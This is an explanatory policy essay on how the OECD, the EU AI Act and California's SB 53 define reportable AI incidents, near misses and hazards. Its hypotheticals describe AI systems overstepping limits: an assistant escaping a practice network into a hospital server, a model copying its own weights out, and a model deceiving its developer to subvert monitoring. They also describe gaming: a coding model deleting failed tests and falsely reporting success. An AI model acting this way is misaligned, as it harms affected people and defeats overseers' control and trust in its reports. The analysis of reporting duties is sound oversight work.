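# Harm-based and hazard-based definitions of reportable AI incidents

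## Harm, near miss, hazard and capability: the terms behind a reporting duty

A mandatory incident report is a notice that a company must send to a public authority when a type of event listed in law happens with a product it makes or runs. Airlines, hospitals and medical device makers already file such reports, and lawmakers have begun to ask the same of AI developers. Every such law must define a reporting trigger, which is the fact that creates the duty to report. Under a harm-based definition, the trigger is an injury, a loss or another harm listed in the law, and the company does not have to report until that harm has occurred. A hazard-based definition also covers events and conditions that could lead to harm but have not done so. The choice matters for AI because a system's capabilities may grow after its release, and a product can have a dangerous capability for months before anyone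 is harmed by it.

### Who reports, and what an authority can learn

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries where accidents can kill, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides. Where reporting is compulsory, companies usually report to their regulator, and the duty generally covers severe harm. Voluntary channels, such as the one American pilots use to report near misses, cover much of what the compulsory duty does not.

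For general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models), the two authors found only two jurisdictions with a reporting mandate in July 2025. China requires providers to report illegal content, whether or not it causes harm. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines by the harm that has resulted. California has since passed SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models and defines a "critical safety incident" by four conditions, any one of which is enough.

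The usual argument for reporting duties is that testing before release will miss some problems. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial adverse outcome, so governments need a way to monitor what AI does once people are using it.

A regulator has other sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models then sort the AI stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset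 of incidents and hazards. That subset is presumably skewed, since a death or a fraud makes the news more readily than a worrying result in a developer's test records. A legal duty is one of the few reliable ways to get developers to disclose those records.

The definition matters because companies can keep whatever falls outside it to themselves, and there is some evidence that they pay attention to its limits. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari (2023) on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data from notification. Companies in those states did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key, although the encryption then protected nobody. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. Complaints are an indirect measure, however, and stolen data is a simpler matter than a misbehaving AI system.

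### The OECD's definitions, and where near misses go

The OECD's expert group drew on a comparison of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before it settled its vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which at least one AI system, through its "development, use or malfunction", leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

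- injury or harm to the health of a person or a group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The categories of harm on the list cover more than their names suggest. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. A listed harm can also occur before a system is on the market. For example, a developer may infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary information.

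The definition of a serious AI incident opens with the same words as the definition of an AI incident but sets a higher threshold for each type of harm. The event must lead to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of human rights or a serious breach of laws meant to protect rights; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

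The definition of an AI hazard matches that of an AI incident, except that the development, use or malfunction of the system "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, and so to one of the same four harms. A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or something worse. The definitions don't specify how likely an outcome must be to count as plausible.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late intervention. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, so in the OECD's vocabulary a near miss is never an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of documented cases, does count near misses as incidents. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI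 system played a meaningful part.

They define near harm fairly strictly. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents. A statute that required companies to "report AI incidents" without defining the term would therefore cover near misses on one reasonable reading but not on another.

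The OECD's terms do not oblige anyone to report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) now supplements them with a form designed for both compulsory and voluntary schemes. Seven of its 29 fields are obligatory. One is severity, with options ranging from hazard through serious incident to disaster, so the same form can be used to report a danger or a death. Another is the type of harm, so a person reporting a hazard has to name a harm that has not happened. National law determines whether a company must submit the form.

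### Three questions inside one contrast

The two-way contrast between harm-based and hazard-based definitions combines three questions that a legislature can answer separately.

Definitions of a reportable AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to clone a voice and persuades a woman to send him her savings. If the transfer goes through, harm has occurred under any definition. If a bank clerk grows suspicious and stops it, the AI system has done the same thing and the fraudster has learned just as much about how well it works, but a strictly harm-based reporting duty does not apply. Near misses like this may be far more common than cases of harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016) in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents led to no harm, 18 per cent to minor or temporary harm and under 1 per cent to major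 harm. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded more than 99 per cent of those reports. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but it would be surprising if near misses were rare.

Definitions also differ in which harms count and how severe they must be. One of the cases that open Wei and Heim's paper is a $25.6 million fraud that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. The fraud is an AI incident under the OECD's definition, since financial loss is harm to property. A law that covered only catastrophes, with a threshold of, say, a billion dollars, would exclude it. These criteria are separate from whether a law requires actual harm. A law that requires it can still bring in far more reports than one that doesn't, if the first lists many kinds of harm and the second covers only threats of mass death.

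Another question is whether a reporting duty should require an event or whether a standing condition is enough. A publicly released chatbot might, for example, give working instructions for breaking into a water utility to anyone who phrased the request in a certain way, even if nobody has yet done so. In that case nothing has happened, and nobody has been harmed or narrowly escaped harm, but most people would want the regulator to know.

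Two years after its launch, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criterion for inclusion. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) attributes this to an "eventy" definition, under which some risk had to be realised before a submission could be entered. The database now has a second category, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack is entered as an issue.

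The OECD's position is less clear. The word "circumstance" in its definitions seems to cover a standing condition, and Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. But they give a different reason for the wording, which is that small incidents or hazards can add up to a serious one, and their summary describes a hazard simply as "an event". They also say that hazards are not simply AI models in general. The better reading is probably that a specific dangerous condition in a specific system qualifies and the mere existence of a powerful model does not, though a company that preferred not to report could dispute this reading.

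Harm can also occur without a distinct event. A hiring filter that slightly marks down one group of applicants every working day for a year harms people steadily, but there is no single event that could be given a date. Both harm-based and hazard-based definitions can therefore either require a distinct event or cover ongoing conditions.

### How a released system gains a capability

A capability is something a system can do when it performs at its best or is well prompted, whether or not it has done it yet. A system's capabilities can change after release. A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and normally keeps fixed afterwards. But the model is only part of the system people use. Atherton and McGregor also include the interfaces, tools, data, operators and workflows around it, and any of these can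 change while the parameters stay the same.

The most straightforward way for a model to gain a new capability is further training, either by the developer for an update or by a customer using its own data. Skills are not neatly separated inside a model, so training meant to make it better at programming may also make it better at finding security holes in other people's programs.

New tools can also make a model more capable. A model that can only write code may produce code that doesn't work. If it can run the code, read the error messages and try again, it can finish tasks that it couldn't before.

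Memory adds to a system's capability more slowly, through use, and no one has to release anything new. A system that keeps notes between sessions can carry on a task for days and reuse a method or password it found in an earlier session.

Better prompting is an awkward case because it could be said to reveal a capability the model already had, not add a new one. Results can improve sharply when someone finds a better way to word a request, or writes a program that breaks a job into steps and has several copies of the model check one another's work. Whether the capability is new hardly matters to an authority, since the public can get more out of the system either way.

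Most of these changes are ordinary product improvements that customers pay for, but a reporting scheme can easily miss them. Wei and Heim note that capabilities can emerge unexpectedly after deployment and lead to unanticipated kinds of incident. The definition of an AI system that the OECD uses says that "adaptiveness after deployment" varies between systems. Yet when Perset and colleagues cut 88 candidate criteria down to the 29 fields of their form, they did not keep a separate field for a model's capacity to evolve before or after deployment. A reporter can give the system's name and version and describe the rest in free text. If the change came from a customer's new tool or from the system's own notes, the version number may not change.

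### Five stages from capability to harm

It helps to place any reporting trigger on a scale. Suppose an AI assistant maintains websites for a software company's customers, and a new memory function has left it able to collect passwords and use them to break into other machines.

1. The capability exists unobserved. The assistant could break into another machine, but it has not done so and nobody has checked.
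2. Someone observes the capability in a test, a log or ordinary use. An engineer reading through test records finds that the assistant has put together a working break-in on a practice machine where it had permission to try.
3. A control fails without outside effect. The assistant gets past the block that should confine it to the practice network and reaches another of the developer's own computers, where it changes nothing.
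4. A near miss occurs. The assistant enters a hospital's server and is about to wipe the patient records when a technician happens to notice and cuts the connection.
5. Harm occurs. The records are gone, and a patient gets the wrong drug.

The four terms are ordered by closeness to harm, but a real case need not pass through every stage. Sometimes people learn of a capability only after it has caused harm. Whether an event is a near miss or a harm also depends on which harms the definition lists. A lawyer might well call the entry into the hospital's server a harm in itself, regardless of what happened to the records.

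Existing vocabularies divide this scale in different places. Wei and Heim use "issue" for a dangerous condition in a system, including one already exposed to the outside world, and "incident" for near misses and harm. The first three rows below involve some interpretation, because none of the definitions was written for these stages.

| Stage | Perset and Aranda | Atherton and McGregor | Wei and Heim |
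|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists unobserved | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Nothing to record | Issue |
| Capability observed | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Issue | Issue |
| Control fails, no outside effect | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Usually an issue | Near miss if harm could have followed, otherwise an issue |
| Near miss | Hazard | Incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Incident |
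| Harm | Incident | Incident | Incident |

The OECD's terms and those of Wei and Heim both track how far a risk has materialised. The engineer's discovery does not change that, so neither set of terms separates an observed capability from an unobserved one. The distinction matters in law because a duty to report a particular capability, however broad its trigger, can apply only once someone has observed the capability. Only a different kind of law, a duty to test or monitor, can uncover capabilities that no one has noticed.

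Wei and Heim note that some hazards may be discoverable only by outside experts or by red-teamers, who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The customer who added the tool may also know more than the developer about what the system can now do. If the law puts the duty on the developer alone, the authority will hear of the capability only if one of these people tells the developer or reports it to the authority voluntarily.

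## The EU AI Act's serious incident

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These are companies that supply AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and biometrics, or for regulated products such as lifts and toys. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Both duties depend on the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

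- a person dies or suffers serious harm to health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption in its management or operation;
- there is an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

An event that leads to none of these is not a serious incident, however close it came.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many terms in this definition are undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised this. Most of the available detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and set a deadline of 7 November for comments, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). Lawyers expected the final version to apply from 2 August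 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, but as of early October 2026 it does not seem to have appeared. The draft is unfinished in places. For example, a list of when a provider must communicate with the bodies that certify products breaks off after its introductory words.

### Incident or malfunctioning

The Act does not define "incident" on its own, and it creates no duty to report incidents that are not serious. In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction occurs when a function does not work as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission advises against a strict distinction between the two terms and gives the same examples for both: misclassifications,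 significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

This requirement is easy to meet, since most AI systems misclassify something every day. Whether an event is reportable therefore depends almost entirely on its consequences.

The wording is better suited to a system that gets worse than to one that gets more capable. A system that has become able to break into computers has not fallen short of its documented performance. It would have to be reported as "unexpected system behaviour", and that phrase seems to require that the system did something, not just that it could.

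### What "leads to" requires

Under the European Commission's test, an incident causes a harm if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred without the incident. Article 73(2) requires only a likely causal link, so a provider that learns of an injury and has good reason to suspect its own system cannot wait for proof before reporting. The harm itself must have happened, even if its link to the malfunction is uncertain.

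The word "indirectly" extends the definition to include harms that result from someone else's decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. In another, a recruitment system rejects highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applicants who passed. The provider still has a duty to report in both cases, even though a human makes the final decision.

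The Commission would also limit causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. A provider might argue that a customer's home-made tool or unusual prompt was an unexpected use. If that argument succeeded, the provider would not have to report a serious injury that a newly acquired capability helped cause.

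The draft has no explicit rule on near misses, but several passages suggest that the Commission intends to exclude them. The draft says that other EU laws usually define incidents by their actual or potential consequences, but that those definitions do not apply to the AI Act. It also cites the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards. Finally, it compares the Act with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, under which an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption. Such an incident also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act only if it has actually caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible.

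Two passages in the draft soften this a little. Under the first, serious harm to health includes medical or surgical treatment given to prevent a life-threatening condition or a lasting impairment, so the event is reportable even if surgeons operate in time and the patient recovers completely. Under the second, a provider that does not yet know whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible should still send an initial report.

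The exclusion of near misses fits poorly with the first purpose the Commission lists in the same document, which is to provide an "early warning system" for potentially harmful patterns and important risks. A harm-based duty can provide early warning when small harms precede large ones. For example, an authority that hears about the first few hundred applicants rejected by a biased recruitment tool can protect later applicants. The duty provides much less warning when the first harm is also the most severe.

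### How much the four outcomes cover

The threshold for infrastructure is very high because the disruption must be irreversible. The European Commission's indicators include the rebuilding of physical infrastructure, contamination of water or soil, the loss of patient records or civil registries that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and the permanent loss of a rail junction or power substation that would take years to replace. On this reading, a malfunction that blacked out a whole country for a day would not qualify under the infrastructure criterion if power returned and the equipment survived, but it would become reportable if someone died or was seriously injured as a result.

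Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. These tests suit a car or a building but are difficult to apply to money in a bank account, and the draft, unlike the OECD, does not expressly count financial loss as harm to property. For the environment, the Commission borrows criteria from the EU's environmental liability and environmental crime directives, such as how extensive the damage is, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

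The fundamental-rights limb is much wider than the others. It covers a breach of law, without the word "serious", and requires no injury or financial loss. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy, personal data and equality, among other rights, and a large body of EU law implements it. Read literally, the limb applies if a shortlisting tool has unlawfully screened out one woman because of her sex, even if she never learns why. The definition is still harm-based because the infringement must have taken place, but it can cover many events that no one would call accidents.

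The Commission proposes to read this part of the definition narrowly. It argues that because Article 73 covers only serious incidents, providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Otherwise, authorities would receive a flow of information that required no action. The Commission's examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from some backgrounds.

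The Commission's worry about volume is reasonable, but the words "on a large scale" are not in Article 3(49), and a court might decline to add them. The draft is also not quite consistent. It illustrates indirect causation with one person who is refused a loan after a credit-scoring system wrongly flags them as unreliable. That case would presumably not be reportable under the large-scale test.

This limb also matters because it is the only one that applies to some high-risk systems. Under Article 73(9) and (10), providers whose systems already come under equivalent reporting rules, or are medical devices, report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft applies this limit to AI in electricity, gas, water and road traffic and to parts of finance. One of its examples is a maintenance system that ranks pipe replacements using a variable correlated with the ethnic make-up of a neighbourhood,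 so that disadvantaged groups wait longer for safe water. If the same system contaminated the supply, the duty to report would arise under other laws.

Some of those other laws are hazard-based. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators of essential services to notify authorities within 24 hours of incidents that significantly disrupt a service or could do so. An authority may therefore learn of a near miss at a waterworks. But the report will come from the operator, who may know little about how the AI system works, and it may go to an authority with no particular responsibility for AI.

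### What Article 73 requires, and from when

A provider must immediately report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's draft sets out the deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. The general deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it could not otherwise meet the deadline.

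The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. In the Commission's view, Article 73(3) covers such an infringement only if it is also a serious incident. Without that condition, Article 73 would seem to contain a hazard-based trigger, because the Act's definition of widespread infringement includes acts that are merely "likely to harm" the collective interests of individuals.

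After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, which includes assessing the risk and taking corrective action. The provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work) must inform the provider when it identifies a serious incident. The Commission interprets this to mean within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider in that time, it takes over the provider's obligations.

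Almost none of this is likely to bind anyone yet. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 as part of a larger package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated it from the package and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old one arrived.

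According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and biometrics, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. But the timeline of the Act in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including business registration requirement* lists serious-incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026.

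The two accounts may be compatible. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it could formally apply before it covers any systems. On that view, a company selling recruitment software has no duty to report until December 2027. The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, providers of high-risk systems under the sole authority of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, must report serious incidents directly to that office.

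### How "might lead" disappeared

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was hazard-based. It covered any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead to" a listed harm. The changes that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 kept those words, extended the definition to malfunctions, and added breaches of fundamental rights to the list of harms. EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, prints the two versions side by side.

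| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident | Incident or malfunctioning | Incident or malfunctioning |
| Link to the outcome | Leads, might have led or might lead | Leads, might have led or might lead | Leads |
| Fundamental rights in the definition | Not listed | Breach of rights protected under EU law | Infringement of obligations meant to protect rights |

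The narrower wording came from the Council, in which the governments of the member states negotiate. Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's consolidated version of the negotiated text, marks the origin of each provision. Beside the opening words of the definition, which by then read simply "leads to", the entry is "Council Mandate". The Council had settled its mandate in December 2022, before Parliament voted, so the governments had already dropped the words when talks between the two institutions began. Parliament gave way in those talks, which produced a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. (The word "irreversible" is harder to trace. The consolidated version attributes it to the Commission's proposal, but it is missing from the proposal as EUR-Lex reproduces it.)

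The consolidated version gives no reason for the change, and the governments do not seem to have explained it publicly. The most likely reason is the number of reports the 2021 text would have required. Any misclassification by a high-risk system might lead to harm at some point, and that text did not say how probable the harm had to be or how soon it had to be expected. In 2025 the Commission also pointed to the volume of reports when it argued for reading the fundamental-rights part of the definition narrowly, but that is weak evidence of what governments wanted three years earlier.

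The legislators could have limited the number of reports without deleting both phrases. "Might have led" describes a near miss, which is a specific past event that an engineer can investigate. "Might lead" is much broader and could cover a standing condition in a product that has never hurt anybody. If the legislators had removed only "might lead", the Act would have covered near misses without requiring providers to report every conceivable danger.

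### Article 55 and general-purpose models

The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use. The website assistant in the earlier five-stage example, which learned to break into other machines, would probably not be high-risk, because website maintenance is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The relevant duty for such a system is in Article 55(1)(c), which covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are, broadly, models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models available. Their providers must track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus's postponement for high-risk systems does not affect it.

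Article 55 places its reporting duty on the providers of models, but it relies on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which, as the European Commission acknowledges, covers only AI systems. Often one company trains the model and another builds the system around it. If the second company's system malfunctions and someone dies, a serious incident has clearly occurred, but it is less clear when the model provider must report it. The model provider may not even know about it. Other events involve a model but no system. If a thief copies a model's parameters from the developer's server, it is hard to identify an AI system that has malfunctioned.

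The Act also singles out these models partly because of harms that have not happened yet, but its definition requires providers to report only harms that have occurred. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the definition with Recital 110, the passage in the Act's preamble on systemic risk, which includes "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in relation to major accidents, the disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health.

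The draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, so it does not address this problem. For general-purpose models, the Commission refers providers to its separate guidelines on their obligations, which explain how it applies the term, and to a reporting template it has promised to publish. It also refers them to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign and use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Commitment 9 in the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents.

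Most of the outcomes in Commitment 9 of the Code follow Article 3(49), but it adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which are reportable even if no one is injured. Signatories have five days to send an initial report of such a breach. The Code includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, which means copying a model's parameters to somewhere outside the developer's control. It also includes self-exfiltration, in which the model makes the copy itself.

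This extends the Act's list. When someone copies a model's weights, the developer can still use the original, so the copying would be unlikely to count as serious harm to property under the draft guidance's test of whether the owner can still use the property. Under Article 3(49) alone, a model could escape to a server in another country and the escape might not be reportable until the model caused damage there.

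The extension has two limits. First, the Code cannot amend the Act, so a developer that has not signed the Code could argue that its reporting duty covers only the four statutory outcomes. Second, the breach must have occurred. If a test shows that a model could copy itself out of a secure network, Commitment 9's breach category does not apply, because the model has not exfiltrated anything. The Code deals with changes in a model's capabilities through updates to the reports that signatories write about their models.

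### Two cases in which nobody is hurt

Suppose an AI component monitors a lift's doorway and signals the motor when it is safe to move. It mistakes a passenger in a dark coat for an empty doorway, and the lift starts to rise while she is stepping in. A maintenance worker nearby hits the emergency stop, and she is unhurt. The component malfunctioned, and the provider may have a complete record of it, but this is not a serious incident because it led to none of the four outcomes. If the lift had broken her leg, the provider would have had 15 days to report, even though the fault and its relevance to other buildings with that component would have been the same.

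Repetition would not change the answer. If the fault occurred in 40 buildings in a month and somebody reached the button every time, the provider would still not have to report under Article 73. The 2021 wording would have covered the very first case, because the malfunction might have led to a death. (The 2021 definition did not mention malfunctions by name, but a lift that moves with a passenger in the doorway is an incident in any ordinary sense of the word.)

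The website assistant's break-in on the practice machine, which an engineer found in its test records, is a harder case. The assistant did what the test required, so it is doubtful that there was an incident or malfunctioning, and there was certainly no listed outcome. Article 55 does not require a report, and would not require one even if further tests proved that the assistant could also break into a hospital's network.

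The result might be different if the records contained evidence that the assistant had already used the capability, for example by entering a customer's computer and copying personal data. That could infringe EU data protection law and so come under the fundamental-rights limb, though the model's developer would no doubt question whether an infringement affecting one customer was large-scale. A signatory to the Code would also have to consider whether there had been a serious cybersecurity breach. The engineer could have learned much the same about the assistant's capabilities from either set of records, but only the second contains anything the developer might have to report.

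Even the 2021 wording would not have settled whether the case of the practice machine was reportable. "Might lead" covered the danger, but the danger had to arise from an "incident", and a successful test is not obviously one. Articles 20 and 79 impose separate duties for high-risk systems that present a risk, whether or not a serious incident has occurred, but the assistant would first have to count as high-risk.

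## California's critical safety incident

California's SB 53 would cover the developer of the website assistant, whatever customers used it for, if the model behind it was trained with enough computation. The Governor signed the Act on 29 September 2025. It applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Further training by the developer counts towards that total. A foundation model is a general model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

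The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a critical safety incident in section 22757.11(d). It has four limbs:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
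4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three parts of the definition are harm-based. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it covers only a model deceiving its developer.

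### The duty to report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public can also send reports, but the Office is only required to review those from developers. The Office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least equivalent.

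The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, it must produce an anonymised summary every year.

A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of the nearly final bill. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the analysis mentions no such penalty for them. The developer first judges whether an event fits one of the four categories, so the Office may never hear of an event that the developer thinks falls outside them.

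### Stolen weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's involvement. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can remove its safeguards by training it further. But under the first part of the definition, a theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

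Suppose a criminal group copies a developer's weights in March, removes the safeguards, and in November uses the model to design a poison that puts a man in hospital. The developer may have known about the theft since March, but it has nothing to report under this part of the definition until it learns that the model was used in the poisoning. It may never find out, because the stolen copy runs on the group's own machines and sends no records back. By contrast, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have to report the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach.

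The more natural reading applies the condition about death or injury to unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration alike, because all three share one grammatical object, the weights. A lawyer could still argue that the condition qualifies only exfiltration, the last item in the list, which would make unauthorised access reportable by itself.

### Catastrophic risk and the second limb

The second limb depends on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or there is over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The outcome must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

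- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. According to the September analysis, a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property.

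These conditions leave out some very large losses. If a criminal guides a model step by step through a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage to a payments network, the damage doesn't arise from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines one, because a human supervised the attack. The exception is if the model also evaded somebody's control. A model that commits a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each may also fall outside the definition, because no single incident exceeds $1 billion, although the total does.

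The second limb is less clear about how much harm it requires, since it sets no minimum. It probably requires the outcome by which the Act defines the risk, which is one involving more than 50 people or $1 billion. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people, and the agent kills three. On this reading the incident would not meet the second limb, although it could be argued that the risk has materialised and harm has resulted.

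The word "foreseeable" could cause disputes when a model gains a capability after release. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the capability, so the harm did not come from a catastrophic risk. A court might be skeptical of this argument. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, reprints a letter in which supporters of the bill point out that large developers themselves warn of serious risks from their systems.

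### Loss of control

The third limb has a much lower threshold for injury. It requires only one death or bodily injury, and the injury need not be serious, so a broken wrist would be enough. In this respect it is broader than the EU definition, which requires serious harm to a person's health.

The Act does not define loss of control, which ordinarily means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user set and they cannot prevent it at the time. The website assistant's intrusion into the hospital's server would probably qualify, but it would become reportable under the third limb only when a patient received the wrong drug and was harmed. If the assistant wiped the records and the hospital spent $3 million restoring them, but no patient was harmed, the third limb would not apply. Property damage counts only under the second limb, and only if it exceeds $1 billion.

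### Deception of the developer

The fourth limb does not require harm, but it does impose five conditions, and each of them could be hard to apply.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", which the Act does not define. A model that openly switches off a monitoring program has defeated a control without deceiving anybody. It is harder to classify a model that finds an engineer's password in a file and logs in with it. The computer records the engineer as the user, which will mislead anyone who reads the log, but the model may have used the password only because it worked. The Act does not specify whether a technique is deceptive because of its purpose or its effect.

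The deception must be directed against the frontier developer. Suppose a bank runs a model on its own computers, and the model falsifies the activity records that the bank's security staff rely on. The bank is a user, so this does not seem to qualify. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of a "frontier developer or user", whereas the fourth limb mentions only the developer, and the difference looks deliberate. But if the bank forwards its records to the developer, which uses them to watch for misuse, the model has also indirectly deceived the developer.

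The deception must be aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding model that deletes the tests its program failed, then reports that the program passed every test, might be trying to escape scrutiny or just to appear to have finished the job. If the developer uses the same test results to decide whether the model is safe to leave unsupervised, it may be impossible to separate the two aims. This part of the definition does not seem to require success. A model that tries and fails to fool a monitoring system has still used deceptive techniques to subvert it, so some near misses can be covered.

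Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count. The exception is sensible because developers would have less reason to test for deception if every successful test produced a report to the state. It is harder to apply when the test was for something else. For example, a developer might test a model's hacking skills and find that the model had deceived the system supervising the test to get a better score. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception should not apply. The developer might argue that a hacking test encourages a model to get round every barrier it meets, including the supervision.

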